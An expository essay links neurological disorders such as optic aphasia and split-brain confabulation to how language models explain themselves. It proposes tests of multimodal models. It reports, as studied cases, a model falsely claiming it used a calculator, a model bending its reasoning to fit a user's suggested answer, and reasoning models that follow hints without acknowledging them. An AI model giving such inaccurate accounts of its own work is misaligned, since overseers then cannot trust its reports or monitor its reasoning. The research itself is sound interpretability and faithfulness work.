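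They chose the amount of damage so that errors in naming pictures would fall between 30% and 40%, roughly the median for published patients. The 36.8% therefore reflects that choice, and the informative result is how much better the network did on the other tasks at the same level of damage. Like patients' errors, the network's errors tended to be related in meaning to the right answer or to repeat a recent answer. The repetitions depended on a mechanism that Mozer and colleagues had included to make recently used patterns easier to reach. In *Superadditive Effects of Multiple Lesions in a Connectionist Architecture*, Sitton, Mozer and Farah (2000) later used optic aphasia to argue against the habit of explaining each disorder by damage to a single component.

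A 1966 experiment by Bisiach fits the idea. People with anomia but not agnosia were asked to name pictures of common objects. They did best with full-colour paintings, worse with line drawings and worst with line drawings covered in stray marks. The poorer pictures reduced naming more than recognition, in effect adding a mild visual problem to an existing problem with names.

The theory also predicts that, if two tasks are equally difficult, patients should make more errors when they gesture in response to sight than when they name from sound, because damage early in a chain affects everything after it. An account based on a single clean cut does not predict this. AA's scores for miming and for naming from definitions differ in this direction, but they are a poor test because the tasks were not matched for difficulty and she had trouble with gestures generally.

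### One store of meaning with specialised regions

McGuire and Plaut started from the observation that things that look alike often have similar uses but need not have similar names. The handle and hollow shape of a cup suggest how to hold it and drink from it, but nothing about its appearance suggests the word "cup". A blurred impression of an object may therefore be enough to produce the right gesture but not the right name.

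They showed how much this matters with a network that had 20 input units, 40 middle units and 20 output units. One version learned to reproduce each of 100 random patterns, so similar inputs had similar outputs. The other learned to pair the same inputs with unrelated patterns, as objects are paired with names. Removing 1% of the connections between the input and middle units left the first version unharmed but cut the second to 78% correct. With 10% removed, the first scored 87% and the second 3.7%. The experiment shows that equal damage can impair two tasks unequally, though it exaggerates the difference because real gestures are much less regular than copying a pattern.

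Plaut's *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics* (2002) suggests why damage might affect particular combinations of sense and response. Plaut trained a network to map sight and touch to names and gestures through one shared store of meaning with no internal divisions, and he favoured short connections. Units near the speech output came to contribute more to naming, and units near the action output contributed more to gesture. Damaging the connections from vision to the region near the speech output impaired naming by sight far more than gesturing by sight or naming by touch.

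Plaut's network was also better at naming the action associated with an object than at naming the object, a pattern reported in some patients. AA did not show this pattern, naming 23 of 30 drawings of objects and 20 of 28 drawings of actions, with no reliable difference. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but her result does not support this part of the theory.

Coslett and Saffran's right-hemisphere theory and Plaut's theory both allow partial information about meaning to survive, and they predict many of the same test scores. They differ more clearly over anatomy and reading. Coslett and Saffran's theory requires the right hemisphere to do the recognising, and their patients' reading profile supports this. Plaut's network has no separate right-hemisphere store, so it needs further assumptions to explain that profile.

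### Were the other tests simply easier?

One weakness in the evidence for intact recognition in optic aphasia is that the tests patients pass may need less precise information than naming does. AA only had to tell tools from animals and vegetables to sort a hammer with the tools, but she had to distinguish it from every other tool to name it.

Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, tested this with a patient called DHY. She had the usual signs of optic aphasia, including good scores on naming by touch and on nonverbal tests of meaning. When they changed the nonverbal tests to require more detailed knowledge, she was far less accurate. They concluded that seeing an object gave her only part of its meaning. If so, optic aphasia can be explained without two stores of meaning, and it is closer to agnosia than its name suggests.

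Chanoine, Ferreira and colleagues (1998), in *Optic aphasia with pure alexia*, similarly suggested that their patient's disorder might be a mild form of associative visual agnosia. The patient always matched an envelope with a stamp when the alternatives were a cube and some stairs, but performed at chance on subtler items, such as matching a palm tree with a pyramid instead of a fir tree.

Pointing to a named picture has the same weakness, because the patient chooses from a few candidates. Jules F. did this well, but when the examiners left out the correct picture, he pointed to something related in meaning and did not seem to notice that it was missing. Gestures are also less specific than names. Miming putting on a sock looks much like miming putting on a shoe, and an object's shape may suggest a gesture even to someone who doesn't know what the object is.

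Ambiguous gestures cannot explain all the results. A needle looks rather like a toothpick, and a bowl rather like a helmet, but people use the objects in each pair differently. Jules F. made no gesturing errors with a large set of pictures, although he misnamed more than a quarter of the things he saw. The wrong names he gave usually belonged to objects with different gestures, as a hat and a boot have. He must have known a good deal about what he saw, although correct gestures do not show that he knew everything he needed to name it.

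Defenders of intact recognition also argue that difficult matching tests lead people to rely on words. The colour patient shows that this can happen, and it may explain some of AA's errors. But almost any failure on a nonverbal test could be explained away like this. The colour patient's case is convincing because he sorted the same chips correctly once he stopped relying on their names. DHY and Chanoine's patient would need a similar check, for example a task with equally fine distinctions that people with severe anomia for every sense can still do. If those people pass, a lack of words probably isn't why others fail.

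Several differences between the two disorders give better grounds for rejecting the idea that optic aphasia is merely a weaker agnosia. People with associative agnosia recognise real objects better than photographs, and photographs better than drawings, whereas picture quality makes little or no difference to naming in optic aphasia. Wrong names in agnosia tend to belong to things that look similar, while those in optic aphasia tend to be related in meaning or carried over from earlier answers. People with agnosia also struggle to recognise objects and places in daily life, and people with optic aphasia mostly do not. Everyday settings make recognition easier, however, because a kitchen or a workshop narrows down what an object could be.

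Some patients are hard to classify. In *Optic Aphasia*, Kwon and Lee described KD, a 79-year-old man who named none of 60 pictures but found 35 of the 60 names from verbal descriptions, and who named 19 of 20 objects by touch. He used objects normally at home and could point to them when he heard their names. But he could not mime their use, and he correctly picked the two related objects from a set of three 24 times out of 30. Kwon and Lee diagnosed mainly optic aphasia with some features of agnosia.

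The objection therefore refutes the claim that people with optic aphasia can access everything they know about an object by seeing it. These patients can still show more than they can say about what they see. The objection leaves open whether this is because the path to language is broken, because incomplete information arrives by a working path, or both.

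## Why do patients and models give a confident wrong answer instead of none?

Geschwind and Kaplan's patient held a half-dollar in his left hand and said it was a cigarette lighter, instead of saying he didn't know. When they asked whether it had corners, he replied, "Oh, yes, there's one, there's another." A coin has no corners but many lighters do, so he was probably describing what the word "lighter" brought to mind.

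Confabulation is a sincere but false answer that fills a gap in what the speaker can access. Geschwind explained the imaginary corners as he had the wrong names: the speech area received nothing from the region that felt the coin. Further questions led only to more invented answers.

He warned that patients' explanations of their own deficits can mislead an examiner in the same way. One man who could no longer read blamed "blindness in his right eye". The resident doctors correctly took him to mean that he could not see things on his right, but they mistakenly accepted this as the reason he couldn't read until someone pointed out that he could still name objects. Another patient, whom Heinrich Lissauer described in 1889, said after misidentifying an object that his eyes had deceived him at first. But when the examiner asked whether it now looked different, he vigorously denied it and blamed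 his poor memory.

Doctors easily discount such statements in other conditions. If a man with severe memory loss says that his examiner spent the previous evening with him in a bar, doctors don't try to explain why he hallucinated the examiner. Geschwind thought neurologists were less careful with failures of recognition, and had wasted much time analysing perceptual disorders that existed only in patients' descriptions. He concluded that people cannot describe the activity of a brain region that has no connection to their speech area, but not that introspection is always useless.

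### Why the gap goes unnoticed

People blinded by eye disease usually know they are blind, but some people blinded by strokes at the back of both hemispheres deny it, even without marked dementia. Geschwind took this as a sign that confabulation depends on where the damage is. He thought it more likely after damage to association cortex, which links the sensory areas to the rest of the brain, than after damage to the sensory areas themselves. Dementia and confusion also make it more likely, whatever the deficit.

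He tentatively proposed a mechanism. Visual association areas may always send the speech area some signal, including one for darkness. If a stroke destroys only the primary visual cortex, the association areas still signal darkness, and the patient reports seeing nothing. If it destroys the association areas or their fibres, the speech area receives no signal. This never happens in a healthy brain, so the missing signal does not register as darkness, and the speech area may respond to stray activity instead.

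The evidence for this was thin. In 1962 Elizabeth Warrington studied people who were blind in one half of their visual field and found that some of them reported seeing a whole circle when shown only part of one. These people often had damage to parietal association cortex, as Geschwind's theory predicts. But 9 of the 11 who did this had a tumour or signs of mental deterioration, compared with 3 of the 9 who rarely completed shapes. Geschwind acknowledged that general decline could explain the difference.

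He also saw a confused patient who gave bizarre names to objects in his hand but could not pick them out of a group afterwards. This man had lost feeling in the hand, so he had no hidden information about the objects. His wrong names alone would not have distinguished him from Geschwind and Kaplan's patient.

### The chicken and the shovel

In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked a split-brain patient to explain an action that his speaking hemisphere had not chosen. Gazzaniga described the experiment in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. From a set of smaller pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why his left hand had chosen the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

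Unlike the man with the coin, this patient knew what the object was. He could see the shovel, but he gave a false reason for choosing it. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for explanations of events, including the person's own behaviour. In another example, from Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, the patient gets up after his right hemisphere receives the command "Walk". Asked why, he says he is going into the house to get a Coke.

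Gazzaniga also cited a guessing game as evidence that this tendency belongs to the left hemisphere. A light appears at random, 80% of the time at the top of a screen and otherwise at the bottom. Always guessing "top" is right 80% of the time, and both rats and the right hemisphere come to do this. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

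The shovel answer does not require a special mechanism. The patient could see a chicken and a shovel, and the question implied he had a reason. A stranger watching him might have made the same guess. Gazzaniga's account doesn't predict when a patient will explain and when he will say "I don't know". A few memorable replies cannot show how often each happens.

Gazzaniga cautioned against generalising from one patient to another. His first three patients turned out to have unusually good language in the right hemisphere. Thirteen years after his surgery, J.W. began to speak about things shown to his right hemisphere. With a patient like that, an examiner can't assume that a spoken explanation comes from the hemisphere that didn't see the picture.

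### Healthy people explain choices they did not make

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgments, and instead explain those judgments using the context and their general beliefs about how such decisions are made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this work alongside later "choice blindness" experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues.

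Johansson asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials he secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring that face. They worded these explanations much like the ones they gave for real choices. Johansson could tell that they were wrong only because he had recorded the original choice.

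Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups. If an influence shifts a group's average, some members may still be right to say that it did not affect them. Choice blindness largely avoids this objection because the experimenter knows what each person chose. In 2021 Rebouillat and colleagues studied choice blindness with a brain-computer interface and found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received, so the effect does not show that people invent everything. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could still be highly confident in a wrong report.

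What people can report also depends on what they are asked. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting the information one is attending to during a task and explaining why one did something, which requires further inference. A 2011 analysis of 94 studies fits this distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance.

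### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using parts that are easier to interpret, called features, and mapped which features contributed to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One estimated the total at about 92. The other determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

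When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This was partly right, because the circuit did combine the 6 and the 9. But instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the circuit made a rough estimate of the whole sum.

The map is a hypothesis drawn from the imitation network, so it needs checking on the model itself. The researchers tested the last-digit feature on a different task, completing a journal citation with the year 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model gave 1998 instead. Other models also depart from the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating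 these helices.

The same Anthropic study included a closer match to the shovel story. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do without a tool. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, although their method could have missed one. In another version, the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

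Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, connect the addition example with Gazzaniga's patients and choice blindness. They hold that people have genuine introspection, but that it is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thought. They suggest that the J-space may have a similar limit, but note that this isn't yet well documented. The addition example cannot show whether it does, because it comes from an older model than the one in which researchers described the J-space, and they had not looked for a J-space in the older model.

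### Reasons that leave out the hint

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which should make it easier to see what influenced them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by the user, a black square marking the suggested option, and what looked like leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

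Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young reads this gap as suppression, but it could also be brevity, because an answer to a chemistry question doesn't usually list everything that influenced it.

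Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on a larger scale with 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. According to its report, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, every model still followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic had stated that its recent models had largely stopped using hints. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

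A right hint counts only if the model gets the question wrong without it, which left some models with as few as 11 such questions on one of the two tests. A model might also solve the problem properly on a second attempt, and so have no use of the hint to report. When the researchers excluded questions that a model ever got right without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all 30 models. It was 21 points when they counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the model appeared to rely on it.

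This gap may arise because models look for reasons that fit an answer. A model can take a right answer from the hint and still write a convincing solution, because there are good arguments for that answer. There are fewer for a wrong answer, so the hint is the most obvious reason to give. The rerun did not test this explanation.

The rates are less certain than the gap. In the rerun, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 also found far more acknowledgements in R1's reasoning than they had reported, but when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the result was close to the original figure. The newest models show only a summary of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 rarely acknowledged the wrong hints it followed, but the summary may have left out an acknowledgement that was in the full text.

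### Can a model misexplain itself without a broken pathway?

Anthropic explains the addition example by how Claude was trained, not by a disconnection. Claude learned to produce correct sums and separately learned to write explanations like those in its training text, and nothing required its explanations to match how it computes the sums. People who explain addition describe carrying the 1, and hardly anyone describes estimating 92 and looking up the last digit.

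Geschwind and Kaplan's patient had lost a connection that let him name what he felt, but there is no evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku ever had access to its estimate in a form it could describe. In this respect it is more like Nisbett and Wilson's healthy subjects, who explained themselves using general beliefs. The question "How did you get that?" may also have been ambiguous, because it can be a request to justify the answer, and the school method does justify 95.

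A simple check would be to disable one of the two pathways and ask the model the question again, or to ask it how someone else got 95. If it describes carrying the 1 every time, it is describing addition in general. It might still be able to describe its own method after different training or with a better question.

The hint experiments are an even poorer match for disconnection anomia, because the information the models leave out is in the prompt, in words. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion, together with material that revealed the user's views. When the answers matched those views, the models' reasoning was less likely to include a statement that the answer was being tailored if the material came from a tool, such as an email search, than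 if the same text was in the user's message. Such statements were also less likely if the models had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than if a summary stated them outright.

When 11 of the models saw the material alone and had to say which side it favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time. They could therefore name the information, even though it was absent from their reasoning. This looks a little like optic aphasia, in which a name is available by one route and not by another. But the models may not have registered the material's influence on their answers, or they may have left it out, as some models do after training that penalises disclosure. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), by contrast, 11 models tended to write out how they decoded a hint, even when they could have decoded it silently.

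## What does the clinical pattern predict about language models, and how would one test it?

A model would match disconnection anomia more closely than an unmentioned hint does if it could act on some information but could state that information only when it arrived in another way. The six predictions below extrapolate to language models from the patients of Geschwind and the neurologists who followed him. Most of the examples use a multimodal model that sees a picture of a hammer and calls it a spoon.

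### Six predictions

The model should be able to use information about an object it cannot name. Geschwind noted reports of patients who could not identify a glass of water but picked it up and drank from it a few minutes later. A comparable test is to show the model a picture of a hammer it cannot name and ask which of several jobs the object is good for. Researchers would check that a probe can detect the hammer in the model's activations, then replace those activations with ones from a picture of a saw. If the model's choice changes from driving nails to cutting wood, it was using the information in those activations.

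A language model gives almost all its answers in text, so none of its tasks is as clearly nonverbal as drinking from a glass. It might also produce the object's name internally and then infer the object's use from that name, as the colour patient seems to have done with his chips. If a model labels the hammer a spoon and gives its use as stirring soup, it has probably inferred the use from the wrong name. Researchers should ask for the name and the use in separate runs, so that neither answer influences the other.

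People with optic aphasia can name an object by touch when they can't name it by sight. Similarly, a model that can't name a hammer in a picture should answer "hammer" when it reads about a tool with a heavy metal head for driving nails. If it can't, its problem is not limited to pictures.

A list of possible names should not help if the disconnection is complete, since Geschwind and Kaplan's patient usually passed over the right name when he heard it. If some information gets through, a list can help a great deal. In *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere*, Myers (1984) tested the split-brain patient L.B. When L.B. knew only that he would see common objects on his left, he named none of eight drawings, even after seeing each one three times. After Myers told him the names and let him look at the drawings freely, he named them all. So a model that succeeds with a list may still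 have a partial disconnection.

The model should give fluent wrong answers, and any details it adds should fit the wrong name, like the corners on the imaginary cigarette lighter. Such answers would be weak evidence, because a model may also invent details when it has no information about a picture. Researchers could compare its answers with those it gives for a blank image. Patients don't always invent answers. Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues (1995), in *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli*, showed J.W. 100 line drawings on his left. He named about a quarter of them, but his most frequent response was that he didn't know or hadn't seen anything.

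Wrong names should get closer to the right one as more information gets through, as Geschwind proposed. Researchers can test this directly in a model by adding different amounts of noise to the vectors that carry the picture. In one experiment, J.W. gave broad answers, such as "wild animal" for a deer, for 32% of pictures on his left and 29% of those on his right, where he had no disconnection, so these answers don't clearly support the prediction. Researchers would therefore need to compare a model's errors with those it makes on pictures without added noise.

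Bekir and colleagues proposed a threshold to explain BT's recovery. If a model has a similar threshold, its naming might stay poor over a range of noise levels and then improve suddenly.

Finally, an indirect route should help with naming. Geschwind used this idea to explain why some people who can no longer read can still name objects. He proposed that the sight of an object calls up memories of how it feels, and that these cross to the language areas through an undamaged part of the corpus callosum. DDC's slow, step-by-step route in *Visual integration across fixation* is another possible example. A model could describe a pictured object's shape or draw it, then name the object from its own output. To test whether that output carries enough information to name the object, researchers can give it to a second copy of the model that has not seen the picture.

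### Other explanations for a wrong name

A model may fail to report what a picture shows for four main reasons other than disconnection. The first is ignorance, where the object's identity never reached the language model. The second is a general word-finding failure, where the model can't produce the word by any route. The third is override by prior expectation, where the model has information from the picture but gives the usual answer, such as saying that a chessboard with seven rows has eight. The fourth is withholding, where the model could give the answer but does not, because of its training or instructions.

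| Test | Ignorance | General word-finding failure | Disconnection | Override by expectation | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe detect the answer? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model use it in another task? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless expectation affects that task too | Yes, unless it hides the answer there too |
| Can it give the answer by another route? | Yes | No | Yes | Usually | Probably not |
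| Can it pick the answer from close alternatives? | No | Often | No, or sometimes if the disconnection is partial | Yes, if the usual answer is not on the list | Depends on its incentives |
| What are its wrong answers like? | Guesses | Related words or descriptions | Unrelated, or related if the disconnection is partial | The usual answer | Refusals or false answers |
| What is most likely to help? | A clearer picture | A cue, such as the first letter | Its own drawing or description | A case with no usual answer | A different instruction or incentive |

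These are expectations, and a model may have more than one problem at once. Ignorance and disconnection look alike if researchers test only naming, since in both cases the model fails to name an object from a picture but can name it from a description. They differ in whether the model can use the information for tasks other than naming.

Override can also be a reasonable response to uncertain evidence. Suppose the model has learned that 95% of chessboards have eight rows and the rest have seven, and the evidence it extracts from a picture favours seven by 10 to 1. The odds in favour of eight fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, so eight is still the better answer. A model that answers eight has weighed the evidence correctly, even though a probe might detect the seven rows.

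Withholding is the hardest of the four to exclude, because researchers may not have found the right prompt. They could check their method by training a copy of the model to hide names it normally gives readily. If their prompts cannot recover those names, failing to recover a name from the original model is only weak evidence that the model isn't withholding it.

### Sixteen objects and one bit

A model can sort pictures by category perfectly without having enough information to name the objects in them. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely objects, eight tools and eight animals. Identifying one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, or four yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities.

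Suppose the pathway to speech can carry only one of two signals for each picture, "tool" or "animal". That 1 bit is enough to sort the pictures perfectly. For naming, no strategy does better on average than choosing one name for each signal, such as "hammer" for every tool and "dog" for every animal. This gives the right name for two of the sixteen objects, or 1 in 8.

| Task | Score with the signal | Score by guessing |
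|---|---|---|
| Sort into tools and animals | 100% | 50% |
| Choose between "hammer" and "dog" for a hammer | 100% | 50% |
| Choose between "hammer" and "saw" for a hammer | 50% | 50% |
| Name any of the sixteen objects | 12.5% | 6.25% |

The same limit applies to probes. A probe that separates tools from animals does not show that the activations contain enough information to identify the hammer. Researchers need a probe that distinguishes all sixteen objects, or at least similar ones such as hammers and saws, to show that. Likewise, AA's perfect sorting of pictures into animals, vegetables and tools required no more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per picture.

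The 1-in-8 limit holds only if the pathway has exactly two signals. A pathway that carries 1 bit on average can allow more correct naming. For example, it might deliver the right name about 49% of the time and one of the other fifteen at random the rest of the time. A speaker relying on it would name 49% of the objects correctly but sort only 73% correctly. Researchers therefore need to know which information gets through, as well as how much.

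Myers's other main patient, N.G., was better at naming digits when there were fewer possible answers. When a digit appeared on her left, she named it correctly 83% of the time if it was one of two she knew to expect, but only 42% of the time if it was one of eight. She picked out the matching digit on that side 96% of the time in both tests, so her right hemisphere could identify the digits.

N.G. scored lower with eight possible digits than with two, but the same narrow pathway could explain both scores. Fano's inequality gives the least information that must have crossed to produce a given accuracy. For N.G., that minimum is about 0.35 bits per digit with two possibilities and 0.38 with eight. The actual amounts could be higher, and each estimate rests on only a few trials.

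Accuracy scores can also miss information entirely. In some runs with two letters, N.G. almost always called each letter by the other's name. She could therefore tell them apart, but researchers who counted only her correct answers would have concluded that nothing crossed between her hemispheres. The same could happen with a model, so researchers should check whether its wrong names vary systematically with the objects.

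A narrow pathway can carry more information if the speaker uses it repeatedly. Four yes-or-no signals are enough to identify one of sixteen objects, and J.W. did something similar when his left hand pointed up or down to correct his spoken guesses. A model might likewise get around a one-bit limit by writing several steps before answering. A test that allows only a one-word answer would not reveal this ability, but allowing unlimited reasoning might hide the disconnection.

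### Processing cannot restore lost information

The sixteen-object example illustrates the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory. Let X be the object, Z the model's activations and R its report. If the object can affect the report only through the activations, so that X → Z → R, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; Z).

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the object and the activations, the average number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the object. The inequality means that the report cannot contain more information about the object than the activations do. If the vision encoder discards the difference between a hammer and a mallet, no later layer can recover it from the encoder's output.

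A probe's answers also come from the activations, so they cannot contain more information than the activations do. A successful probe shows that the activations contain at least that much information. A probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong kind or had too few examples to train it.

The inequality applies only if Z includes every route from the object to the report. A researcher who probes one layer at one token position may find nothing, while the model answers correctly using information stored at another position. A file name such as "hammer.jpg" would also let the model give the right answer without using the image.

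Even a large gap between I(X; Z) and I(X; R) does not establish a disconnection. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a probe may have learned to decode information that the model itself can't use, so researchers need to compare what the model reports with what it can do, as well as with what a probe can decode.

### A fair test

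Bekir and colleagues' design is a good starting point. They gave patients the same task within one hemisphere and across both, then subtracted the proportion correct across hemispheres from the proportion correct within one. A result near 0 means no disconnection, and a result near 1 means complete disconnection. On the touch test, TJ scored 0.87 and BT scored 0. Because each patient served as his or her own control, generally poor attention alone would not make a patient look disconnected.

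Researchers could test a model by giving it the same sixteen objects as pictures and as written descriptions. For each picture and description, they would ask what the object is called and which of sixteen jobs it suits, with one job for each object. A disconnection between vision and language should impair naming from pictures and leave the other three combinations of format and question intact.

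The tasks need to be equally difficult. Choosing among sixteen jobs requires distinctions as fine as choosing among sixteen names, but sorting tools from animals does not. The descriptions should be no easier than the pictures. Researchers could check this by testing people, or a model that names pictures well, with the pictures blurred and the descriptions shortened by different amounts.

Even then, mild faults in two pathways, one from vision to meaning and one from meaning to names, could together produce the same pattern, as they did in Mozer and colleagues' artificial network. Researchers could check for such faults by using harder versions of the two tasks that each use only one of these pathways, and seeing whether the model does worse than a comparison model.

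Researchers also need to show that the model uses the object's identity when it chooses a job. If they replace the hammer's activations with a saw's, the model should choose a saw's job. If they replace them with activations from a different picture of a hammer, its choice should stay the same, which would show that the replacement itself does not disrupt the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a representation shows that the representation affects the model, but not that the model has introspective access to it.

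Another control measures how well the model could do from the rest of the input, without the information in question. If fifteen of every sixteen pictures showed hammers, a model that always answered "hammer" would be right 94% of the time without using the image. Showing each object equally often prevents this, and asking the same questions with a blank image shows whether their wording helps the model answer.

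A model's reports about its internal states need a stricter version of this control, because the model may be able to infer its state from the input. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which researchers sorted sentences by the activations they produced and asked a model to predict the category. They trained probes on the vectors for the input words alone, before the model had processed them in context. These probes did as well as the model, so the model's success is not evidence of privileged access to its own states.

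Singh and colleagues also tried categories that can't be inferred from a sentence's meaning. They trained a probe on sentences with shuffled labels, which gave them an arbitrary direction in the activations. A model with privileged access to its activations could in principle still report which side of that direction they fell on.

J.W.'s results show why researchers should also test the model with an unannounced object. In Baynes and colleagues' experiment, he named digits on his left with 96% accuracy when there were two possibilities and 58% when there were eight. But when they replaced one of the digits with a 9 without telling him, he never named it and gave other digits from the set instead. He could distinguish 9s from 8s, since he later scored 85% when only those two digits appeared. A model might similarly use a faint signal to choose among familiar names, and adding a seventeenth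 object without announcing it would reveal this.

A low naming score alone does not show that naming is at chance. Bekir and colleagues classed a patient as disconnected if performance across hemispheres was not significantly above chance, but some patients completed only three trials. A model can complete thousands of trials, so researchers can estimate how far above chance its naming might be.

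Researchers can also create a disconnection on purpose. In a model that names pictures normally, they could block every route from the image to the positions where the model writes the name, but leave the routes open when it chooses a job. If their test misses this disconnection, they should not trust it to find one they did not create.

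## Do multimodal models see or draw things they cannot put into words?

Researchers have run parts of such a test on multimodal models. Some compare what a probe can decode from a model's internal representation of a picture with how the model answers questions about that picture. Others compare what a model draws with what it writes. Both comparisons reveal gaps. Most of the gaps between probe results and answers have simpler explanations than a disconnection. The gap between drawing and writing looks more like a disconnection, although it probably comes from how developers train the models.

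### Answers that survive a blurred picture

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much this changed a model's answer. The measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token before and after the blurring:

sensitivity = KL(p(token | picture, question) ‖ p(token | blurred picture, question)).

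KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang tested six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on three sets of questions. KL was below 0.05 for 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had scored this low. For each of the six models, a probe trained on the model's own vision encoder distinguished the blurred pictures from the clear ones with 72–79% accuracy. Yet blurring the picture changed the models' most likely next token on only 2 to 9 of the 83 questions (2–11%). Zhang concluded that the encoder registers the change but the signal often fails to reach the output.

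The probes detected blur, however, and the questions were about something else. A model asked whether there is a dog in the picture should give the same answer when the dog is a little blurred. Zhang also subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probes' accuracy and gets a gap of more than 0.65 for every model. Random guessing would be right half the time, so it would produce a gap of nearly 0.5.

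Many of the unchanged answers were probably also correct. On questions about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 10.5% wrong in the fifth least affected by blurring. On MMVP, a test of visual details, it made fewer mistakes in the least affected fifth (15%) than in the most affected fifth (25%). Asking the models whether part of the picture was blurred would be a better test for a disconnection.

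Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until no outlines were visible. One of their twelve tests was RePOPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture. About half of the answers never changed, and over 90% of those were correct. A model that says "no" whenever it can't make out the object would produce the same pattern, because it would keep all its original "no" answers and most of them would be right. The unchanged answers therefore don't necessarily show knowledge that is independent of the picture. Neither blurring experiment is evidence of a blocked pathway.

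### Positions and arrows

Probes are more informative when they decode the answer to the question the model was asked. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used such probes in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, which tested three models on simple scatter plots of up to 16 coloured shapes on a grid. The models had to count the shapes, give their coordinates and calculate distances and averages. All three always counted correctly when there was one shape and never did when there were 16. When asked to list coordinates, Meta's LLaMA-3.2 11B was 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on crowded ones. But probes on the vision encoders of all three models recovered the positions with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of coordinates absent from the probes' training data.

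The positions were harder to decode inside the language model than in the vision encoder. Probe accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and never reached the encoder's level in LLaMA, and both models often listed the wrong coordinates. In InternVL3 14B, probe accuracy stayed relatively high, and the model listed coordinates almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on the basic tasks. They concluded that the failures arise mainly when information passes from the vision encoder to the language model.

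This result resembles a disconnection in that the information is present on the visual side and the models succeed when they receive it as text. But nobody showed that the models could use a position they were unable to state. They also struggled with distances and averages until they had the coordinates, so the language model seems to have trouble reading out exact positions for any purpose, rather than being able to use them but not report them.

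The researchers also found a contrary result. On plots of 16 to 128 points, giving the models the correct coordinates made them worse at overall judgements, such as whether two quantities were strongly correlated. The models may have been judging the shape of the whole cloud from the picture, without being able to list its points. But an either-or judgement about correlation takes far less information than a list of positions, and the long list of numbers may have been a distraction.

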